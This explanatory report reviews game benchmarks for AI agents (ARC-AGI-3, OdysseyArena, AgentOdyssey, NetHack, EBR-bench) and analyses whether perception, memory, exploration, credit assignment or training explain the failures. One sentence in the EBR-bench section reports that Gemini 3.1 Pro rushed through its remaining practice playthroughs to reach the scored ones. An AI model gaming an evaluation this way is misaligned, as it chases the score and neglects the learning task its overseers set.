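In Sokoban, the perception aid accounted for nearly all of the improvement in o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both could plan a series of pushes once they had the boxes' positions, and the memory aid alone did not improve their scores. This is some of the clearest evidence for the perception explanation in 2025 models. But the three weakest models scored zero under every condition, so accurate perception was not enough for them.

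In 2048, random play scores about 100, and Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored far below that without aids. One likely reason is that a model with no record of its moves keeps choosing a direction that no longer changes the board. The memory aid brought these three models up to roughly the level of random play, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nothing from it. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that memory is essential in 2048.

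The memory aid also provides more than memory. The lessons from o3 identify the moves that led to trouble, which is credit assignment, and o3 was a stronger player than the models receiving them. Any gain could come from having a record, from the diagnosis of mistakes or from a better player's advice.

Exploration hardly comes into these games. The prompts explain the rules, and the ones for 2048 even list good strategies.

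### Remembered games and practised games

As with Pokémon, a model may be remembering a famous game rather than playing it. The researchers did not consider this a problem for the grid games because they have an enormous number of possible positions. For Mario, they shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level and asked six models to put them back in order. The best model got about 31% right, compared with 9% by chance, and models that did better on this test did not reliably play better.

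Ace Attorney was different. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence and cross-examinations from the first two cases, and measured how close the results came to the real script. Models that came closer also scored higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77. The researchers then replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1", reworded the background, required an argument for every action and told the models to forget the game. (The last measure is weak, as Fable 5's notes in Pokémon FireRed showed.)

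The paper reports that the link then disappeared, but among the six models in the follow-up, the correlation only fell from 0.87 to 0.62. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual test of significance, so the result cannot distinguish a weaker link from no link.

The same team tested the training explanation directly by using reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a simplified Sokoban with a single box. Its success rate rose from 11% to 24% on that game, from 9% to 18% on a simplified Tetris it had not practised, and from 7% to 19% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. It did not improve at school maths, and it got worse at database queries. This fits the prediction that practice carries over to similar tasks.

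The size of the benefit is doubtful, though, because those figures come from a prompt that makes the model write out its thoughts before acting. Without that requirement, the untrained model already scored 21% on Sokoban and 38% on WebShop, and training raised these to at most 25% and 44%. Much of the apparent gain may come from the model learning to use an awkward format.

### Stopping the clock

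Games such as Mario keep running while the player thinks, and a language model can take many seconds to choose one move. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this delay hurts performance. It gave models ten popular games from the 1990s, with only the picture on the screen and a general description of the goals and controls. In a second version, VideoGameBench Lite, the game pauses until the model has chosen its next action.

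The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48% of the benchmark in real time and 1.6% of the version that pauses while the model thinks. Slowness did hurt them, since the score roughly tripled with pausing, but even with unlimited time to think they left more than 98% of the benchmark unfinished. Most of the difficulty for these models in the spring of 2025 therefore came from something other than time pressure. Both scores are too close to zero for the comparison to show much about what that was.

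By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 had played the three-dimensional puzzle game Portal (2007) from beginning to end, according to Benchmark.pl's *GPT 6 nauczyło się grać w Portala* (2026), a Polish news report. The player sees through the character's eyes and opens pairs of linked doorways on walls and floors to get across each room. GPT-6 watched the screen, planned its moves and solved the puzzles without human help, at a price that the report warns may shock readers.

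GPT-6's Portal run is good evidence that a 2026 model can read a three-dimensional scene well enough to act in it, which the 2025 results gave no reason to expect. It is weaker evidence about speed, because most of Portal's rooms can be solved at any pace. A few passages need good timing and the final fight has a time limit, but these are much easier for a player who can freeze the game, so the run tests time pressure only to the extent that the game kept running while GPT-6 was thinking. The run doesn't test exploration either, because walkthroughs of every room have been online for almost two decades.

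### Nothing to see and nothing cut

Text adventures have no pictures. The game describes a place in a few sentences, the player types a command such as "take egg", and the game describes the result. *TextQuests* (2025), a Hugging Face post by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, presents a test built on 25 of these games from Infocom, a company popular in the 1980s. Each game can take a person more than 30 hours.

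A model gets up to 500 steps per game, and the harness never shortens the history, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. Each model plays once with the game's official hints and once without. The hints reveal much of what a player would otherwise discover by trying things, so the difference between the two runs roughly measures how much having to discover things hurts performance.

Two of the five explanations should not apply here, because there is no screen to misread and the whole history fits in the context window. The models still lost track of what they had done. In Zork I, they recalled dropping a matchbook in one room when they had dropped it in another. In Wishbringer, most of them climbed a cliff and could not get back down, although they only had to reverse the steps recorded in their history. As the history grew, models became more likely to repeat earlier actions than to form new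 plans.

The information was still inside the context window, as it was when an agent put a refurbished item in its shopping basket. The post attributes the sharp drop to a basic difficulty building and using a mental map. Some of the wandering in Pokémon looked like a result of poor vision, but that may not be the full explanation, because these models got lost in places they only read about.

Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, a smaller experiment, went further by giving models a guide to winning. It tested them on Zork I, in which the player collects 20 treasures for a maximum of 350 points. The models also received the manual and, if they could process images, a map. A person with all these materials scored the full 350 in 360 actions. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222 in 348 actions. The other models tested did much worse,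 and most seemed unable to recover once anything went wrong.

In April 2026 the author added GPT-5.4-pro. According to the post, this was the best run so far, and the model got almost to the end but could not finish because it had died earlier and lost points it needed. However, the results table lists its score as 15, so the run is hard to compare with the others. The run cost about $130 for 400 actions.

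The run by Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, is close to the credit assignment test described earlier, in which the model gets one remark pointing out its decisive mistake. The model followed the guide closely but picked up a leaflet at the start, and much later the extra item kept it from climbing a chimney. The author then added an instruction to drop the leaflet and ran the game a few more times. The model's best score was 98 points, more than any other model had scored at that stage. This only hints that the early mistake was the obstacle, because it comes from one old model that had several tries, while the author ran every other model just once.

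### How much history helps

In *AgentOdyssey*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new text games, with new places, recipes and rules, so that no model could have read a walkthrough. They also quizzed models on each game's world before play and discarded any game where the models already knew too many answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 played 500 steps of one game, Remnant, whose main quest has 24 stages, with different amounts of its recent history in view.

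| Steps of history in view | Main quest stages completed | Correct answers about the game's world afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32% |
| 1 | 0 | 37% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% |
| 10 | 1 | 43% |
| 20 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 3 | 71% |

More history also helped in other games. Across six generated games, GPT-5 completed an average of 48% of the main quest with its full history and 24% with only the last five steps. In Remnant, the full history used about 52,000 tokens per step, compared with 2,400 for the last five steps.

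But a person completed nine stages of Remnant, so a full history closed only a small part of the gap. GPT-5 could use that history, and after the game it correctly answered 92% of questions about its own past. Its knowledge of the game's world grew until about step 300 and then levelled off, which the researchers attributed to it not exploring further. By the end it had picked up only 18 of the 83 kinds of object. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the other models they tried with a full history, also stayed below the human player.

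### Handing over the rules

The most direct way to test exploration is to tell the agent what it would otherwise have to find out. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has four text environments with hidden rules. In Turn On Lights, each switch works only when certain other lights are on or off. In AI Trading, hidden factors drive share prices. In Energy Dispatch, the agent runs a power grid for 120 days and has to infer the cycles in wind and solar output. In Repo System, it installs software packages and can learn how their requirements conflict only from error messages. Each environment has 30 tasks, with a limit of 200 steps in Turn On Lights and 120 in the others.

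The table shows average results for people and two models, first without the rules and then with them. Trading results are profits, and the rest are success rates.

| Environment | People, no rules | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, without → with rules | GPT-5, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn On Lights | 82% | 44% → 100% | 28% → 100% |
| AI Trading | +93% | +68% → +135% | +17% → +132% |
| Repo System | 78% | 66% → 97% | 63% → 97% |
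| Energy Dispatch | 25% | 30% → 17% | 23% → 13% |

Results in three of the four environments match what the exploration explanation predicts. The clearest case is the lights environment, where both models, and much weaker ones, solved every puzzle once they knew the logic. The paper concludes that models reason well from stated rules but are poor at working rules out from experience.

Energy Dispatch does not fit that conclusion. The rules did not help the two best models there, and people managed only 25%. The hard part is probably balancing cost, stability and carbon limits over 120 days, which remains difficult even when the cycles are known.

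Even in the lights, the gap has more than one cause. An agent with the rules in its prompt does not need to remember its experiments or work out which light caused which change, so the 56 points Gemini gained measure exploration, memory and credit assignment together.

The harness may have added to the gap because it kept a record of actions and results but discarded the model's reasoning after each step, as the Zork test did. A model that works out at step 30 that light 3 might depend on light 1 has to work that out again at step 31. GPT-6.2 Astra's different scores with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that such design choices can affect results a great deal.

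In the trading game, a short program that fits a straight-line model to past prices and updates it every day earned +197%, about twice what people made. Language models can easily write such a program, but they couldn't run one in this test because they could only name shares to buy and sell. The result shows that models are poor at estimating hidden factors without running code, but an agent with a programming tool would probably do far better.

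Xu and colleagues also varied the length of the history in Repo System. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded in 71% of attempts with 50 turns of history, 77% with 100, 70% with 150 and 66% with 200. They take this as a sign that models cannot reason well over very long records. But the task ends after 120 steps. If a turn is one step, the 150-turn and 200-turn versions contained the same history, so the 4-point difference between them is noise. The 100-turn version's lead over the 50-turn and 150-turn versions, 6 and 7 points, is not much bigger.

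Length on its own did seem to matter. Gemini's success rate fell from 66% to 10% on a harder set of Repo System tasks, many of which need over 1,000 steps, though that set has only ten tasks per environment.

### Putting labels on failures

Many claims about why agents fail are based on people reading records of failed runs and sorting them by cause. Xu and colleagues sorted 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview by hand and could give a run several labels.

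| Label | What it covers | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Settling on an early strategy without testing alternatives | 38 | 81% |
| Memory | Finding the relevant information, then failing to retrieve it or give it weight | 27 | 57% |
| Stagnation | Repeating useless actions despite clear feedback | 13 | 28% |
| Planning | Failing to form a high-level plan | 2 | 4% |

The labels overlap heavily. The 47 runs have 80 labels between them, and at least 18 runs must have both the exploration label and the memory label. The percentages therefore count some runs more than once, and fixing exploration alone would not make 81% of the runs succeed.

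The paper does not report how often two readers would choose the same label. Its agreement statistics measure how consistently the human players succeeded or failed at the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues had two experts sort failures outside games, the experts agreed only moderately, and there is no obvious reason why sorting failures in games should be easier.

One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. Suppose light 3 works only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent switches on light 2, finds that light 3 now works, and concludes that light 3 needs only light 2. The paper classifies this as a failure of exploration, because the agent did not test the other lights. It is just as much a failure of credit assignment, because the agent attributed the result to light 2 alone when it also depended on light 1 being off. Credit assignment is not on the paper's list, so any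 such errors had to go under another heading.

The low count of planning failures may also understate the problem, because an agent that never discovers the rules never reaches the point where its planning could fail. In the lights environment, the perfect scores with known rules suggest that planning was sound. But Gemini failed most Energy Dispatch tasks even with the rules, so two planning failures in 47 runs is surprisingly few, unless hardly any of those runs came from Energy Dispatch.

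The evidence on repetition is firmer because a program also measured it, counting how often an agent repeated the same action in the same situation without making progress. Models that did this more often succeeded less.

Zhang, Wen and colleagues compiled their own list of failures from the *AgentOdyssey* games. Their agents ignored objects that the current quest did not require, even ones they would later need as ingredients. They kept trying to enter forbidden areas during fights despite repeated error messages, invented recipes that did not exist, and never wrote recipes down although the game let them. The list does not include counts, and its five headings match the five abilities the games were designed to test, so the categories partly reflect that design.

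Both lists include poor exploration and useless repetition. OdysseyArena gives repetition its own category, while *AgentOdyssey* puts it under memory, so a count of "memory failures" would depend on which scheme a reader used.

They disagree most about planning. Agents in the generated games often finished a small errand and then failed to return to the main quest, which the researchers treat as a major weakness. Each OdysseyArena task sets a single overall aim from the start, so an agent there has no separate main quest to return to.

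## ARC-AGI-3: working out an unknown game

OdysseyArena hid the rules from its agents but told them the goal. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, hides both. It consists of 135 small original games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Most of the games are secret, so no model could have read a walkthrough of them. If poor exploration explains why models did badly at games, it should be visible in their results on ARC-AGI-3.

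### The games and the people who tried them

The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They assumed only basic intuitions, such as that objects persist and things bounce.

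Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, which means the foundation keeps them secret but has to send them to the companies whose models it tests. The foundation reserves the last 55 for a competition. Scores in this section are for the semi-private games unless labelled public.

The foundation tried out candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, about ten to a game. It kept a game only if at least two people finished every level without having seen it before, which is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which only 145 (42%) ended in a complete win. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all the candidate games, failed attempts lasted a median of about six minutes, so people more often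 gave up than ran out of time.

### Counting moves

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares $a$, the player's number of moves on a level, with $h$, the human baseline. The baseline is the median among first-time players who finished that level. The level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Matching the baseline earns 100%, taking twice as many moves earns 25%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more, since level $l$ has weight $l$. If a game has $n$ levels and the player finishes the first $k$, the game score is

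$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

and the total is the average over all games.

For example, a game might have five levels with baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 moves. An agent finishes the first four in 10, 40, 30 and 80 moves and never finishes the fifth, so its level scores are 1, 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 0. Weighted by level number, these add up to 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1 = 5.5 points out of 15, or 36.7%. Without finishing the fifth level, the agent could have scored at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

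Under this formula, an agent that gets stuck early scores low. A model that matches the baseline on the first level of a six-level game and gets no further scores 1/21, or 4.8%, on that game. Only moves in the game count, so an agent can reason at any length or run its own programs without lowering its score.

### Under one per cent

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks at about twelve hours.

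Weak perception is an unlikely cause. The models received each board as text, and in a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when it used a harness from Duke University that let it run Python code on its own history. On bp35 it scored 0% either way. The technical paper concludes that reading the board was not the obstacle. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because code could read the board for the model in the Duke harness. The tr87 result does show, however, that the model could win a game it had appeared unable to play.

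The next flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better that spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models on the public games. The foundation's staff wrote down how to win each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that solution, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three recurring patterns but don't report how often each occurred, so the results can't be compared with OdysseyArena's 81% for exploration failures. GPT-5.5 also did not return its reasoning in the standard tests, so the staff relied on a separate run that prompted it to explain itself.

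In the most common pattern, a model observed something correctly but never turned it into a rule. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its fourth move Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour the paint. It never put the two together, and it scored 0%. Eight of the eleven people who tried this game finished it.

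Models also mistook new games for older ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about matching key combinations, as if it were Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. It too scored 0%. In other runs, models mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong. Models had made the same kind of mistake in Pokémon when they took a blue-roofed healing centre for a shop.

Winning a level could also mislead the models. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported the character, because the level was forgiving enough for that to work. Level 2 required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking the outlines to fill them and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the whole game. Since the game has seven levels, the first is worth 1/28 of the total, and the score implies that the baseline player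 needed about 28 moves to clear it. Judged by move count alone, the model had played that level reasonably well.

The two models also failed in different ways. In ar25, where pieces move as mirror images, Opus 4.7 noticed the mirroring by its fourth move and cleared the first level. In level 2 it discovered that the mirror line could move, but then invented rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect, but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. According to ARC Prize, Opus compressed its observations into a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing them at all.

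### What the harness threw away

The harness may also have contributed to GPT-5.5's indecision. In July 2026, after the newer GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, OpenAI examined some of its replays. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of the confusion to the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the long working-out before its reply. The model could still see its past moves and the short comments in its replies, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One board takes 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 boards, only slightly more than Opus 4.7 had used on the opening level of ka59.

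OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings from its own products, compaction and one that keeps the reasoning from move to move. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

The finding makes the replays harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 seemed unable to commit to a theory in ar25, but a model that has to work out the game again at every move would look the same. Opus 4.7 had the opposite problem, which forgetting explains less well. Forgetting may still have contributed, because a model that can see its old conclusion but not the reasons for it has less information to help it correct the conclusion if it turns out to be false. In Pokémon, false notes misled models for days.

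### The scores from July to November

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and began to report scores from two harnesses side by side. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI are preserved reasoning and compaction. The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*; ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of best scores; and Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the year's results.

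| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming the harness, but a score so far above the model's Standard result almost certainly comes from the adapter.

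Many news reports compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different harnesses, and that the like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still an eightfold gain in two months, made without OpenAI's new settings. In November, the order of the two leading models depended on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead with the adapter, and Fable 5.2 was ahead with notes alone.

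### What the two harnesses say about memory

GPT-6 Astra's two best scores are 37 points apart, but those runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does before each move. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the adapter raised the score by 36 points, from 62.7% to 98.6%, and the only change was what the model kept from one move to the next. This is good evidence that forgetting between moves held the model back, and so supports the memory explanation. The adapter run was also cheaper, at $17,332 against $26,098. The foundation ran the model at six levels of effort:

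| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. The foundation runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two in that column are not meaningful. With notes alone, more effort mostly raised the score. This would make sense if the model had to reconstruct its understanding of the game at each move and extra reasoning helped it do so.

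In the top row, the model in the Standard harness scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. That is a guess from one run. In the adapter, the model gained 61 points with no reasoning, though this setting should leave little or no private reasoning to preserve. If so, most of that gain must come from how the adapter handles the rest of the history, and preserved reasoning doesn't fully explain the higher score. The foundation has published no run with only one of the two features switched on, so nobody can say how much of the gain comes from each.

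The adapter also supplies more than memory. Preserved reasoning contains the model's conclusions about which move caused which change and what it planned to test next, so the model does not have to repeat its exploration or credit assignment. The 36 points therefore mix three of the five explanations, as did the gains from revealing the rules in OdysseyArena.

Earlier models may have lacked more than memory. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort level on the semi-private ones. The two sets differ in difficulty, and the foundation's accounts conflict on which is harder, but a gap that wide suggests the newer model was also better at working out the games.

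People can reasonably disagree about which harness makes the fairer comparison with humans. The foundation holds that a general intelligence should manage with its own notes, and the shared interface lets the foundation compare companies on equal terms. But the human testers did not lose their train of thought after each key press, so they never had to write down everything they would need before forgetting it. The models seem to differ a lot in that skill. Without the adapter, Fable 5.2 lost 16 points, GPT-6.2 Astra lost 30 and Gemini 4 Argon lost 48.

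### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI even after models could finish the games. It found instead that models played about as efficiently as people, or better, once they understood how a game worked.

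The baseline is fairly demanding, because it counts only people who finished the level, and on late levels those are the stronger players. But the testers had little reason to save moves, since they earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved. For a person, trying a key takes a second and is often the quickest way to learn something, while a model can think at length before each move without adding to its move count. Astra's result therefore shows that it learned from less experience of the game, but not that it learned with less effort. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for a person's attempt.

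### A shorthand for the game

GPT-6 Astra took notes on the state of a game in a compact notation that it made up as it played. In s5i5, where the player lengthens and shortens coloured arms, one line of a plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the line gives the order and target length of each change. Another entry matches each operation to the coordinates of the button that performs it. In wa30, a line gives the turn number, where the player is, what it is carrying and which way it is facing.

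ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. Each line of the notation commits the model to a definite account of what the objects are and what the controls do to them, which is nearly the opposite of GPT-5.5's trouble in ar25. A wrong account also shows up quickly, because the exact position it predicts won't match the next board. But good notes did not make up for everything the Standard harness discarded, and Astra was scoring 62.7% when it wrote these.

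### Letting the model write a simulator

A model that takes notes has to decide what will matter before it can know. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Duke University team behind the earlier harness, avoids this with a harness of the same name that appends every board, move and outcome to a log. The log is too long for the model's context window, but the model can search it with code. The prompt is only about 30 lines long. The model often also writes a program that simulates the game. In the game s5i5, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed its recorded moves through its simulator and compared the predicted boards with the real ones, then revised a rule that had failed. The simulator is an explicit world model that the agent can check against the log without making another move.

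On the public games, with at most 500 moves per game, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% as an ordinary coding agent and 41.2% with the log. The researchers then took tools away from the version with the log:

| Tools for using the log | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Plus text search | 27.2% |
| Plus Python | 38.3% |
| Plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

When the model had a complete log but could only read it, it did no better than the ordinary coding agent, which had all its tools but no log. Most of the benefit came from being able to analyse the log, for example by finding every move that changed the score, which is closer to credit assignment than to memory. The evidence is indirect, since nobody ran an agent with neither a log nor tools.

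The log helped most where the current board did not show the rules. In m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 with the log wrote a model of the blocks' movement, searched it for routes of more than 50 moves, and scored 100% in all five runs, against 34.2% without the log. In cd82, the paint game, it did well with and without the log because the board largely shows what to do. Yet in replays of its earlier attempts at cd82, GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a sand simulation. A harness with coding tools was enough to prevent that failure, so it depended on how the model was playing.

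Fable 5 scored 94.6% on the public games with a limit of 2,000 moves, at a cost of about $1,500. Public games give weaker evidence than secret ones, and Fox and colleagues note that two of their models came out after the games did, which may have helped those models. Move counts are also less comparable with people's, because an agent can write a simulator and try thousands of moves in it without any of them counting. ARC Prize, which ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, attributes the results to the model and its tools together. In a maze game with guards, Astra built separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions.

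Smaller models can use the same approach. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's competition, using an open Chinese model running offline on a single graphics card. The agent tests its ideas in short bursts of moves and records confirmed rules, reusable scripts and the ideas it has ruled out. Frieder attributes the results to many small choices, including some reinforcement learning in one of the submissions, rather than to any single component. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

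### NetHack

Fox and colleagues also tried PRO-LONG on NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s that is in some ways the opposite of ARC-AGI-3. Its rules are well documented, so models know them from training, but a game can take more than 10,000 moves, the dungeon is different each time, and death is permanent. The score comes from BALROG, a set of game tests for language models. It takes the deepest floor and the highest experience level an agent reached and estimates how often human games that got that far ended in a win, so a score of 25% does not mean that the agent won a quarter of its games.

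Each agent played five games in a row, and agents with a log kept it between games. GPT-5.6's best score in five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Its advantage was small in the first game, before the log held any earlier attempt. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 improved from 5.1% without the log to 11.3% with it. The agents without a log also played five games, so the difference doesn't come just from having more tries. But some of it may come from remembering the dungeon, because all five games started from the same random seed and parts of the map may have repeated.

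The best single run with no earlier games in its log scored 25.7%, and the best run within a series of five games scored 40.8%. These were the highest published NetHack scores for language models when the paper appeared in autumn 2026. The top score on BALROG's leaderboard was GPT-6 Astra's 20.6%, from five separate games with no tools and only the last 16 observations in view. Fox and colleagues beat it with an older model, but they could pick the best result from ten series of five games, and the best score tends to rise with the number of attempts. Even 40.8% is far below the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores of the same season. Knowing the rules was not enough for models to master NetHack, as one would expect of a very long game in which some errors are fatal.

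### What the games leave out

ARC Prize says that GPT-6 Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence. It describes the games as tightly bounded, with deterministic rules and fixed goals, and says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. Deterministic rules make learning much easier. If the same move in the same position always has the same effect, a player can learn that effect from one observation, and a simulator that matches everything observed so far is probably right. In a game with dice or shuffled cards, a good decision can lose, so the player needs many trials to find out that it was good.

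The games are also short. People usually finish one in about eight minutes, and GPT-5.5 with the log finished all of cd82 in about 213 moves. Most mistakes set the player back only a few moves, since the player can undo a move or restart a level. Because these errors are recoverable, a capable agent should nearly always finish such a game. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a good test of discovering rules, but it barely tests whether an agent can keep to a plan over thousands of decisions.

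Models may also have practised on similar games. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer could still train it on thousands of games in the same style. The technical paper warns of this and argues that something like it had already happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning without being told it. No such evidence has appeared for ARC-AGI-3, but the public games had been available for more than five months when GPT-6 Astra took the test, and OpenAI has not said whether it trained the model on anything similar.

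## Earthborne Rangers: learning from repeated play

ARC-AGI-3's games are too short to show whether an agent gets better at a long game by playing it many times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built EBR-bench to measure this. An agent repeatedly plays the opening part of the board game Earthborne Rangers, and only its last attempts count. The launch report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), found very little evidence of learning. By the end of the year, several models did better after practice, though Epoch had changed the test several times by then.

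### The game and the set-up

In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness over a series of in-game days, overcoming obstacles and pursuing objectives. A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 days. EBR-bench uses the first five, which take an experienced person two to four hours. Mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

Epoch chose Earthborne Rangers to rule out some common reasons for failure. The game is fairly obscure, so a model is unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. It consists almost entirely of cards, which the harness presents as text, so weak vision should matter little. The main picture is a map, and models that can't read it can use a text tool to find routes. The agent also gets the rulebook, so it doesn't have to discover what its moves do, as it would in ARC-AGI-3. It still has to work out a good strategy, such as which cards to take and which dangers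 to deal with first.

The score is the number of objectives the player achieves, out of 21. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the objectives are a mix of completed missions, unlocked rewards and notable events, and the agent has to find out which achievements count. A standard run now has ten playthroughs. The first eight are for learning, and the better score from the last two is the run's "topline" score. The agent knows this from the start. It can look up cards, read reference files and keep a folder of notes.

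The notes matter a lot because the history is so long. Compaction usually triggers when the history reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times in a single playthrough. By the third playthrough, an agent's only record of the first is its notes and whatever survived in the summaries.

### Flat scores in July

The July report followed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro through 30 playthroughs. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives scored by an experienced human player. Shorter runs of ten playthroughs showed no learning either. The newer models outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 from 2025, but only because they started higher.

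Epoch ran each model only one to three times, and its expert figure came from one player's recollection of a recent game. With so few runs, Epoch could have missed a gain of about one objective, but it is unlikely to have missed a steady climb towards 20. Epoch guessed that a newcomer would score between 0 and 8 on a first attempt, usually near the bottom of that range, which would mean the models began better than many people would.

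Gemini 3.1 Pro had 24 practice playthroughs, but from the 21st on it ended each one as quickly as it could to get to the six that counted.

### Why fatigue caps the score

Epoch traced most of the low scores to one mechanic. The player starts with a deck of 24 cards, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. Creatures and obstacles cause "fatigue", which moves cards from the top of the deck to a separate stack. The deck therefore represents the player's health, remaining time and supply of useful cards.

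Epoch's figures for fatigue and for the length of a day fit a simple formula. If $f$ is the average fatigue per round, the number of rounds in a day is

$$R = \frac{24}{1+f}$$

The 1 is presumably the card that the player draws each round. The last column below multiplies the result by five days.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | Rounds in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 | 75 |
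| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 39 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 | 27 |

The models were about halfway between random play and an expert in fatigue, but only a quarter of the way in rounds, because each card saved adds more rounds when fatigue is already low. Cutting fatigue from 3.5 to 2.1 adds about two and a half rounds to a day, while cutting it from 2.1 to 0.6 adds more than seven.

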